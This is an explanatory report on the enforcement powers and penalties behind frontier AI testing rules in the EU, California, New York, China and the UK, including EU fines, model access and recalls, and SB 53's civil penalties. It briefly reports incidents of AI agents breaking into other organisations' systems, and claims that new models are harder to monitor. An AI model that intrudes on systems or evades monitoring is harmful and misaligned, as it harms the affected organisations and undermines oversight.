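# Penalties and enforcement powers behind frontier AI testing rules in the EU, the United States, China and the UK

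## What can stand behind a duty to test

Frontier AI testing rules are laws and voluntary arrangements under which frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, check those models for dangerous capabilities. The European Union, California and China have such rules in force. New York's take effect on January 1, 2027, and the United Kingdom relies on developers' cooperation. The rules differ in what they require, and even more in the consequences of ignoring them. In the EU, a company that ignores them risks a fine set as a share of its worldwide sales, while in the UK it risks little beyond bad publicity.

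A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, or could do the harm by itself. Testers set the model a task that stands in for the harmful one, give it the tools a real user might have, and score how far it gets. In October 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models, published a test of whether leading coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. The worry was that restricting access to a risky biological tool loses much of its value if an agent can rebuild the tool from the paper describing it. AISI's first two years of testing also covered cyber security, autonomous behaviour and the strength of models' safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

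### What each jurisdiction asks for

Only the EU has a law that explicitly requires frontier developers to test for such risks. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act covers "GPAI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their providers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and must mitigate the risks. According to *Recital 114*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, providers should carry out these evaluations particularly before a model first goes on the market.

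California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to keep their own safety promises. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in Public.Law's copy, a large frontier developer (one with over $500 million in annual revenue) must write, publish and follow a safety framework describing how it tests for and manages catastrophic risks. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model.

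The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duty, in nearly identical wording. It also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

China regulates the service offered to the public. Under Article 17 of its Interim Measures on generative AI, a company whose service has "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. The quotation is from the English text held by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law.

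The UK has no frontier AI statute. AISI tests the models that developers agree to share with it. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee judged this arrangement insufficient.

The offence of "failing to test" differs between jurisdictions, and some have no such offence. A developer that evaluates its most capable model badly breaches EU law directly. In California, the same developer breaches the law if it departs from its own framework, omits a required document or misleads the public about what it did. The California statute lists ten topics that every framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside assessors, but each company decides how demanding its framework is, so a company that promised little testing could do little.

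### Four questions about enforcement

What a duty is worth in practice depends on the answers to four questions:

- How does anyone discover the failure?
- Who may act on it?
- What can they impose?
- How long does it take?

Detecting violations is probably the hardest part of enforcement, since the developer runs most of the tests and holds most of the records. Some rules therefore require developers to hand over evidence routinely. Large frontier developers in California and New York must send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, unless they set or agree another schedule. New York will also require any frontier developer to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 72 hours. Both states let companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security if they describe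 and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

An authority can also investigate directly. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A formal demand for documents is called a request for information.

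Regulators can also get tips from outsiders. A company that builds its product on someone else's model may notice that the provider is neglecting its duties, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets it report this. New York's office will take incident reports from any member of the public. Employees know the most, but they also risk the most by reporting problems. The Commons committee counted weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

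Often only a single office can enforce the rules. In the EU it is the Commission, whose AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. In California only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53, according to Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The RAISE Act likewise gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. If the only office that can bring a case declines to do so, nobody else can, so its budget and political priorities matter as much as the wording of the statute.

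Summaries of these laws tend to leave out how long enforcement takes, including both the wait before an authority has any powers and the length of a case. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. During that year, developers had a legal duty to test that the Commission could not enforce. Once a case opens, hearings, dialogue with the company and court proceedings all take time, and the developer may have replaced the model before they end.

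### Kinds of sanction

A fine is money a company must pay for breaking a rule. It may be a fixed sum or depend on turnover, the company's total annual sales revenue. The law usually sets a penalty cap, the most it allows for one violation, and the actual penalty may be far lower. California and New York both tie the amount to the severity of the violation.

Penalties also differ in whether the authority must go to court first. A civil penalty, in the American sense, is money that a state recovers by suing the company. The state has to prepare a case, the company can contest it, and a judge decides whether the company pays. An authority can impose an administrative sanction itself, without suing first, although the company can usually challenge the decision afterwards. The Commission's fines are administrative sanctions, as are the warnings and suspensions available under Chinese administrative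 law.

New York's RAISE Act uses both routes. The Attorney General has to sue over a missing safety document, an unreported incident or a developer's failure to follow its own framework, so everything that bears on testing goes through the slower route. The easier route applies when a large frontier developer fails to file its disclosure statement. After giving notice and holding a hearing, the new state office can charge the developer for each day of delay. The Act uses the term "civil penalty" for both, but the daily charge is in substance an administrative sanction.

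A market order requires a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to suspend a service. Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission its version of this power, and the AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. For a company that gets its income from one or two models, losing the right to offer one of them in a large market could easily cost more than a fine.

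Reputational pressure needs no legal power. Officials, journalists or rival companies make a failure public, and customers, investors and employees react. The UK's arrangement relies mainly on this pressure, but the Commons committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that a company discloses incidents, or that anyone acts when the government's safety assessment differs from the company's.

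### The expected penalty

Discussion of how large a sanction must be to change a company's behaviour usually starts from *Crime and Punishment*, a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker. Becker observed that no legal system takes obedience for granted, and that governments and private citizens spend money on preventing offences and catching offenders. He treated the offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment, discounted by the chance of escaping it.

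Applied to a testing rule, the argument goes as follows. A company gains an amount G by not complying, for instance because it releases a model sooner. With probability p an authority discovers the failure and sanctions it, and the company then loses an amount F. On average, breaking the rule leaves the company with G − p × F, while following the rule leaves it with zero. A company that does nothing but calculate will therefore comply when

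p × F > G

The left-hand side is the expected penalty: the penalty multiplied by the probability that an authority catches and sanctions the company.

In an invented example, skipping a round of tests lets a company launch a month early, which is worth $20 million, and the penalty, F, is $100 million. There is a 50% chance that the failure to test is discovered. If it is, there is a 40% chance that the authority brings a case, and the case has a 50% chance of success. The overall chance of a penalty, p, is therefore 10%, and the expected penalty is $10 million. This is less than the gain, so the company skips the tests, even though the penalty is five times the gain. To change the decision, p would have to rise above 20% or F above $200 million.

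A sanction deters somewhat more if the company also loses its gain. Taking back the $20 million raises the loss on being caught to $120 million and the expected penalty to $12 million, which is still too little. Recovering the gain helps mostly where authorities catch violators often. A market order can do more, because the company may lose future sales worth many times what it gained by launching early. F therefore has to include everything the company loses through the sanction: the fine, lost sales, legal fees and the customers who leave.

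The probability of a penalty, p, depends on how violations are discovered and who may act on them, while its size, F, depends on the available sanctions. Delay lowers p because evidence goes stale and officials move on. It also weakens the deterrent effect of F, because a penalty due in three years weighs less today than one due next month.

Becker also concluded that a government can save money by spending less on detection and raising the fine enough to keep the expected penalty the same. Catching offenders takes investigators and courts, whereas raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. On this reasoning, a small regulator with a very large penalty cap might deter as well as a big regulator with a modest one. But this holds only for offenders who are indifferent to risk. For people who like taking risks, a higher chance of conviction is a stronger deterrent than a harsher punishment.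 Frontier developers stake large sums on training runs whose results they cannot foresee, so some of them may well like taking risks.

Economists and lawyers usually attach two qualifications to the formula. One is that companies also follow rules for reasons it leaves out or captures only indirectly. Their staff may think testing is right, their competitors may all do it, or their customers may expect it. There is a fair amount of evidence for this in frontier AI. The New York legislature recorded in the RAISE Act that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them disclosed enough. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, with no legal power to demand access to any of them. It also warns that this access, which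 depends on the developers' goodwill, has come under threat. A norm that holds while testing costs little may not survive a close race to release, which is when G is largest.

The other qualification points in the opposite direction, because a company can treat a fine as a price. It pays, carries on, and regards the matter as settled. People who once followed a rule because breaking it was wrong can then start to include the fine in the launch budget. Becker's framework allows for this. He counted the offender's gain as a benefit to society and subtracted it from the harm, so in his framework some offences are worth permitting, provided the offender pays for the damage.

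That reasoning works only if someone knows roughly how large the damage might be, and when a company skips a safety test, nobody does, because the test was the means of finding out. Few fines could cover the potential losses, either. The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An order to keep a model off the market is harder to treat as a price, because it cuts off the sales for which the company broke the rule.

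## The European Union: information requests, model access, market orders and turnover fines

Four articles of the EU AI Act set out the European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models. Article 91 covers requests for information, Article 92 covers model evaluations, Article 93 covers corrective measures up to a recall, and Article 101 covers fines. The AI Office carries out most of the work, but the Act gives the main powers to the Commission as a whole.

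The powers do not yet cover every model. A provider that put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 generally has until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, the blog of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This grace period probably applies to few of the most capable models, because developers replace them so quickly.

### Informal dialogue

The AI Office prefers to start by talking to providers. During the year when developers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce, AI Office officials held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, described these dialogues as "a first tool of choice". It said they would continue after August 2026 and might intensify, and that the AI Office might use its formal powers if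 the dialogues were not enough.

Dialogue takes little effort from either side, and a company may admit more to an official who is not yet building a case. But it carries no penalty. Article 101 attaches fines to formal requests, so a provider that answers vaguely in an informal meeting probably risks nothing worse than a formal request later.

The "structured dialogue" of Article 93 is a more formal step, which the AI Office may also take before it demands access to a model.

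### Requests for information

Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and answers from any provider of a general-purpose model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph 2026, Lawfare) lists technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports among the items the Commission can request. In a case about testing, the useful documents would be records of which evaluations the company ran, on which version of the model, and what it did about the results.

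A provider has a legal duty to answer the Commission's information requests. If it does not respond, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Article 101 does not require a second request, so that step appears to be Commission practice.

Requests for information are limited because the company writes the answer. Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this problem in a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The groups wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about themselves, such as evaluation results and the computing power used, because the most demanding duties rest on those declarations.

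### Evaluations and access to the model

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or when the Act's scientific panel of independent experts issues a formal alert about a systemic risk. The Commission can do the evaluation itself or appoint outside experts.

The Commission's level of access greatly affects what its tests can show. The public version of a model has safeguards, so if it does not help with a dangerous task, a tester may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the question. A tester with internal access can switch off the filter to find out.

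The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, 2026, eight days after the powers themselves. When the Commission wants access, it adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and a time limit. The access may include:

- the programming interface that customers use;
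- internal access, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have;
- the source code;
- the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission cannot routinely demand the model's weights. But the provider may not impose technical or other limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The decision can also set minimum speeds, which prevents a company from technically complying with a connection so slow that the tests would take months.

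The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging of its testers' activity, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the testers' questions would learn what the Commission suspects, and could train the next version to do well on those questions.

Outside experts must be independent of the provider. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with that or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to the choice, giving reasons. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel without a selection procedure.

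These conditions make experts harder to find, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have recently worked for a developer or under contract to one. Christoph considered the pool of qualified independent evaluators very small. The Commission has some discretion, since the regulation treats a recent contract as a factor to weigh, not an automatic bar.

### Corrective measures, withdrawal and recall

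Under Article 93, the Commission can request three kinds of measure. It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain duties such as keeping technical documentation. If an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU, it can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

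The duty to test is in Article 55, which the first of these powers does not mention, though this may only be careless drafting. Read literally, Article 93 does not let the Commission simply order a company to run the tests it skipped. The Commission would have to evaluate the model itself and find a serious concern before it could demand mitigation, or else go straight to restricting the model or fining the company. It might still get the missing tests by agreement.

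Restricting a model can mean that certain versions or functions are unavailable in the EU, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A withdrawal stops the supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. The two differ little for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off for everyone. If the developer has published the weights, a recall can hardly succeed, because copies are on machines it does not control.

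Although the Article uses the word "requests", a provider that ignores one faces a fine, with the same cap as for any other failure. A company that expected to earn more than the fine by staying on the market could in theory keep selling and pay it, so even the market order's effect depends partly on the size of the fine. In practice, large customers would probably hesitate to buy a model that the Commission had told its maker to withdraw.

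Many cases may end in negotiated commitments. During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make them legally binding and declare that it sees no grounds for further action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without any finding that they broke the law. This is much faster than years of litigation, and a commitment could easily include the tests that Article 93 does not mention. Its value depends on the wording, and a promise to "strengthen evaluation" would be worth very little. The Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments or if they prove ineffective.

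The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in an emergency, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination.

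Interim measures are the EU's quickest strong sanction, and perhaps the most open to legal challenge. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions them. The Commission created the power in an implementing regulation, a law it adopts itself to fill in the details of an Act. Article 101 authorises it to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards". A developer whose launch the Commission had blocked could argue that an order to keep a product off the market goes beyond such arrangements. The Commission could reply that it can already request a withdrawal under Article 93, and that the regulation only settles the timing.

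### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101*, in the official text consolidated to July 27, 2026, sets the cap at 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can then fine any of four failures:

- breaking the relevant rules of the Act, which include the duty to test;
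- failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Three percent of turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €500 million, so the fixed sum sets the cap only for companies with less turnover than that. For the large developers, the cap is 3% of turnover, which Christoph put at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

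Article 101 sets no lower cap for failures to provide information, although some commentary describes one. Christoph, for instance, gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that ignore a request or refuse access to a model. Such a cap would give some companies a reason to hide evidence. Suppose that a provider with a turnover of €10 billion has skipped its tests and holds records that prove it. Under a 1% cap, it would risk at most €100 million by withholding the records, but €300 million by handing them over. The actual cap creates no such incentive, because withholding the records can bring as large a fine as skipping the tests. Article 101 does not settle whether a provider that did both would face one cap or two.

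Basing the cap on the preceding year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If a provider's turnover triples from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, the maximum fine is €300 million, or 1% of its current turnover.

The requirement of intention or negligence protects a provider that tested properly and still missed something. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, so a contested case about poor testing would probably depend on what a competent tester would have done at the time. That is hard to establish because methods change within months. The Commission would have a stronger case against a company that ran no tests or gave a false answer, since either is much easier to prove.

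The cap is a poor guide to the likely fine. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate as well as dissuasive. The Court of Justice of the European Union then has unlimited jurisdiction to review the decision, which means it can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company that appeals therefore gains time but takes some risk of a larger fine.

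### Periodic penalty payments

A periodic penalty payment is a charge that grows each day or week a company fails to comply. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention such payments, but neither gives the Commission the power to impose them.

The sentence in Article 101 that grants the power mentions only "fines". Periodic penalty payments appear later in the Article, in the list of what the Commission must consider "in fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". The implementing regulation refers to these payments in its rules on time limits but does not create them, and its introductory paragraphs describe Article 101 simply as a power to fine. The regulation could hardly have added a new financial penalty anyway, since its purpose is to set procedure. The drafters most likely copied the phrase from another law that does grant the power to impose such payments.

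If a provider refuses to give the Commission access to its model, it does not face a daily charge like the one New York will levy for late disclosure statements. The Commission must complete the full procedure for a fine, and can take the length of the refusal into account only when it sets the amount.

### How signing the Code of Practice affects a fine

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to Soares. X signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with testing, and Meta did not sign any of it.

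Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account the commitments a provider made in the Code when it sets a fine. The article does not guarantee a discount or immunity, but a company that signed and made an honest effort could reasonably expect a smaller fine. The same provision might also hurt a signatory that skipped tests it had promised in writing to run, because it will find it hard to plead ignorance.

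Signing the Code probably affects how closely the Commission scrutinises a provider more than it affects the size of any fine. Christoph reports that under the Commission's guidelines signatories enjoy "increased trust", while other providers can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. In expected-penalty terms, the Code lowers p, the probability of a sanction, more clearly than F, its size. It does not lower p to zero, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests by October 2026.

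### How long a case can take

The Commission can fine a provider only after following a set procedure, most of which the implementing regulation lays down. It first opens proceedings, though it may use its other powers before then. It then sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider can see the file only after receiving them. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask for more time. The Commission then adopts a decision or closes the case.

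So a fine cannot come less than three weeks after preliminary findings, and neither Article 101 nor the regulation sets a deadline for it. The Commission can no longer fine the conduct once the limitation period ends, which is five years after the conduct or, if the conduct continues, five years after it stops. The period restarts whenever the Commission requests information or access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. Even with restarts, it ends after ten years, not counting time spent in proceedings before the Court.

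Suppose a provider releases a badly tested model in October 2026 and the breach lasts until it withdraws the model in October 2027. The Commission then has until October 2032 to impose a fine. If it sends a request for information in October 2031, the deadline moves to October 2036. The deadline cannot move past October 2037 unless the case goes to court.

These generous limits help the Commission pursue violations that come to light late, for instance through a former employee. They do little to speed up enforcement, and a fine would often concern a model that its developer has already replaced. Only interim measures, or a commitment that the company accepts quickly, seem likely to take effect before the model is replaced.

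### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers for the first time on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it received them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes a document headed "Simple request for information" that was more complex than the heading suggested. Providers whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

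*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests from the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President in charge of technology, told Euractiv that these companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Many of them had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The Commission's questions about safety and security went to a group that included some developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen did not name the companies or say how many there were.

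The safety questions covered four topics, by Virkkunen's account:

- how the company protects its models, digitally and physically, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them;
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators;
- what it does with safety recommendations from outside;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

The second topic, model access, bears most directly on testing. If a developer gives outside evaluators little access, the only evidence of how dangerous its model is comes, in effect, from the developer itself.

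The Commission's August requests went mainly to companies that had no informal contact with the AI Office, according to Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe. Some leading developers received none because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission. This is a sensible use of time for an office with few staff, but it also lets a company put off a formal request, and the fines attached to it, by continuing to talk.

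The Commission's warnings became stronger in September, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. On September 1, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported Virkkunen as saying that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply. Ten days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases. The Commission had still not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing one model from each company, according to Cornelißen, who does not link that access to Article 92.

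dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on October 9 that OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer binding requests. Virkkunen had confirmed this in an interview and added that several Chinese companies had received such requests too, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The AI Office had first reviewed the two American companies' voluntary disclosures and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster Euronews. The Commission had announced in advance that it would use formal powers where dialogue fell short. The Bot Mutiny article also notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

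In November the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine, no compelled evaluation and no market order against a provider of a general-purpose model. The open letter from the three civil society groups urged it to use the whole range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The lack of a fine so far is weak evidence about whether one will come, because three months is a short time for a case of this kind. Christoph recalls that when the Commission began to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms,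 it opened proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

The Commission also has political reasons for caution, because most companies with systemic-risk models are American. Soares reported in July that after the Commission announced a fine against Google under a different digital law, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

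### The AI Office's staff

Days before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) drew attention to the small size of the unit that would evaluate frontier models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, made the same complaint to Soares, counting about 35 people who work on enforcement.

A Commission official gave Soares a higher figure, saying that the AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Both figures may well be right, because the critics counted specialists rather than the whole office. The two teams relevant to a case about testing have 72 people in total. The Commission has also proposed 38 additional posts for the new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

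Those 72 staff deal with copyright and transparency as well as safety. Recent amendments to the Act also put the AI Office in charge of AI systems built on general-purpose models and of AI inside very large online platforms, according to the European Commission's general FAQ. Even if all 38 new posts went to the two teams, they would have 110 staff, while Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

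Touzet advised concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models, which would make the staff shortage less severe. Soares names eight large companies in connection with the Code, and the AI safety team would have about five people for each. Five people can read a company's test reports closely and ask probing questions about them, but they would struggle to repeat the tests on a frontier model with access to its weights. For a full evaluation under Article 92, the Commission would therefore have to rely heavily on outside experts.

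## California: civil penalties under SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, gives the state only one sanction, whereas the European Commission has several to choose from. Under section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but has to win it in court.

### The four punishable failures

A large frontier developer is liable to a penalty if it does any of the following:

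- fails to publish a required document, or to send it to the state, in a form that complies with the law;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own safety framework.

The first failure covers documents that exist but do not comply. A safety framework that omitted one of the ten required topics would presumably count, as would a report on a new model that did not summarise the model's risk assessments.

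The ban on false statements covers what a company says about catastrophic risk from its models, about how it manages that risk, and about whether it follows its framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the September analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The fourth failure, not complying with the framework, has no such exemption. At least on the wording of the section, a company that honestly misreads its own framework has still failed to comply with it, though a judge would probably treat the breach as less severe.

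Smaller frontier developers have duties under SB 53 but face no penalty under this section for breaching them. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty applies only to large developers, judged by the previous calendar year's revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold much could release a leading model and ignore the law without risking a penalty.

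Three business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the revenue threshold while the bill was in the legislature. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build powerful and potentially risky models, and they wanted the law to apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size.

### The incentive to promise little

SB 53 holds a developer only to its own promises, so the developer's exposure to penalties depends on how it words them. The Attorney General has something definite to prove if a developer promised a particular test before every release, but almost nothing if it wrote that it "may" test "where appropriate".

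Legislators changed SB 53 in a way that made it easier for developers to write vague frameworks. According to the committee's July 2025 analysis, the bill then required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". By September it required them only to describe how they "approach" each topic. The business groups welcomed the change.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, and much of the wording is flexible. The framework sorts risks into four categories and describes tiers of severity for three of them. But OpenAI says that it uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", that it "may" seek advice from outside experts, and that most of the tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory". This wording may be honest, because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks well, but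 it also makes a breach harder to prove.

A company can also withdraw a commitment before breaking it. SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. For example, it could remove a test from the framework, release the model a week later, and publish the revised framework and justification two weeks after the release.

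Some factors limit how far a company can protect itself through the wording of its framework. The framework has to cover all ten topics, and a company that described its testing misleadingly would risk a penalty for a false statement. OpenAI uses the same document as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice, so wording that protects it in California could prompt awkward questions from the Commission.

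*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, lists how detailed developers' frameworks should be among the early choices California faces. But the law does not appear to give any state agency the power to set a minimum, so a developer that refused to add detail would probably be within its rights.

### Counting violations

The penalty section does not define a "violation", and the total a company could owe depends heavily on how a court counts. Suppose a framework promises four tests for every new model, and the company skips all four on three models in a row. A court could count:

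- one continuing failure to follow the framework, for at most $1 million;
- one violation per model, for at most $3 million;
- one violation per skipped test, for at most $12 million;
- two violations per skipped test, if the company also left each one out of a required report, for at most $24 million.

Counting each omission in a report as a separate violation is a strained reading, because a report with four omissions is still one document. A daily count also seems unlikely, because the section doesn't mention days, whereas New York's legislature explicitly wrote a daily charge for late disclosure statements into the RAISE Act. A long breach might still be treated as more severe and so lead to a higher penalty.

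The amount of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, but the section also does not explain how to measure severity. A judge might consider how dangerous the model was, whether the company acted deliberately, or whether anyone was hurt. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, even $24 million in penalties would be about 0.24% of one year's revenue.

### No power to inspect or to stop a release

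SB 53 gives the state no power to inspect a developer's records, test its models or halt a release. California's Office of Emergency Services relies on the incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments that companies send it.

SB 1047, an earlier bill by SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, would have given California much stronger powers. It would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, required independent audits, and given the Attorney General access to unredacted safety records. The state could also have sought injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, objecting that it applied strict standards to large models even if they weren't used in risky settings.

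Other California laws may fill part of the gap. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas in an investigation and would likely demand the unredacted documents that companies have to keep. The state's Unfair Competition Law also lets the Attorney General seek injunctions against unlawful business practices. A court would be more likely to order a company to publish a missing report than to take a model off the market, because SB 53 does not make it illegal to release a dangerous model.

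Supporters and critics disagree about how much checking the law allows. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies can verify what they say. One of these co-writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group that first proposed this approach for California, and has since joined Anthropic. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The text of the law supports ARI on this. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), published by Stanford Law School, scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and similarly found that companies have to disclose what they intend to do, but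 nobody has to confirm that they did it.

### How the cap fell from $10 million to $1 million

SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 9, 2025, Senator Wiener announced amendments that turned it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from his office. At that point, the bill included a civil penalty but left the amount blank. That month, the Assembly's privacy committee proposed fuller enforcement provisions and annual independent audits starting in 2030.

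A later version of the bill set several tiers of penalties, up to $10 million. In early September legislators replaced the tiers with a single cap of $1 million and removed the audits. According to the committee's September analysis, these changes were a response to the bill's opponents. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise says the bill was weakened because of technology industry lobbying. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of the groups behind the bill, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken it, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025).

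The enacted penalty section of SB 53 has no tier of up to $10 million for the worst violations, though some summaries still mention one.

The business groups thought even $1 million was too much. They argued that a company could face the full amount for "a possible paperwork error", which would punish developers acting in good faith without preventing any harm. They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could act.

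The first objection is fairly weak, because the penalty depends on severity and a judge need not impose $1 million for a missing page. The proposed grace period, which legislators did not include, would have mattered much more. It would have let a company that had left out a required risk assessment wait for someone to notice, publish the assessment within 60 days and pay nothing.

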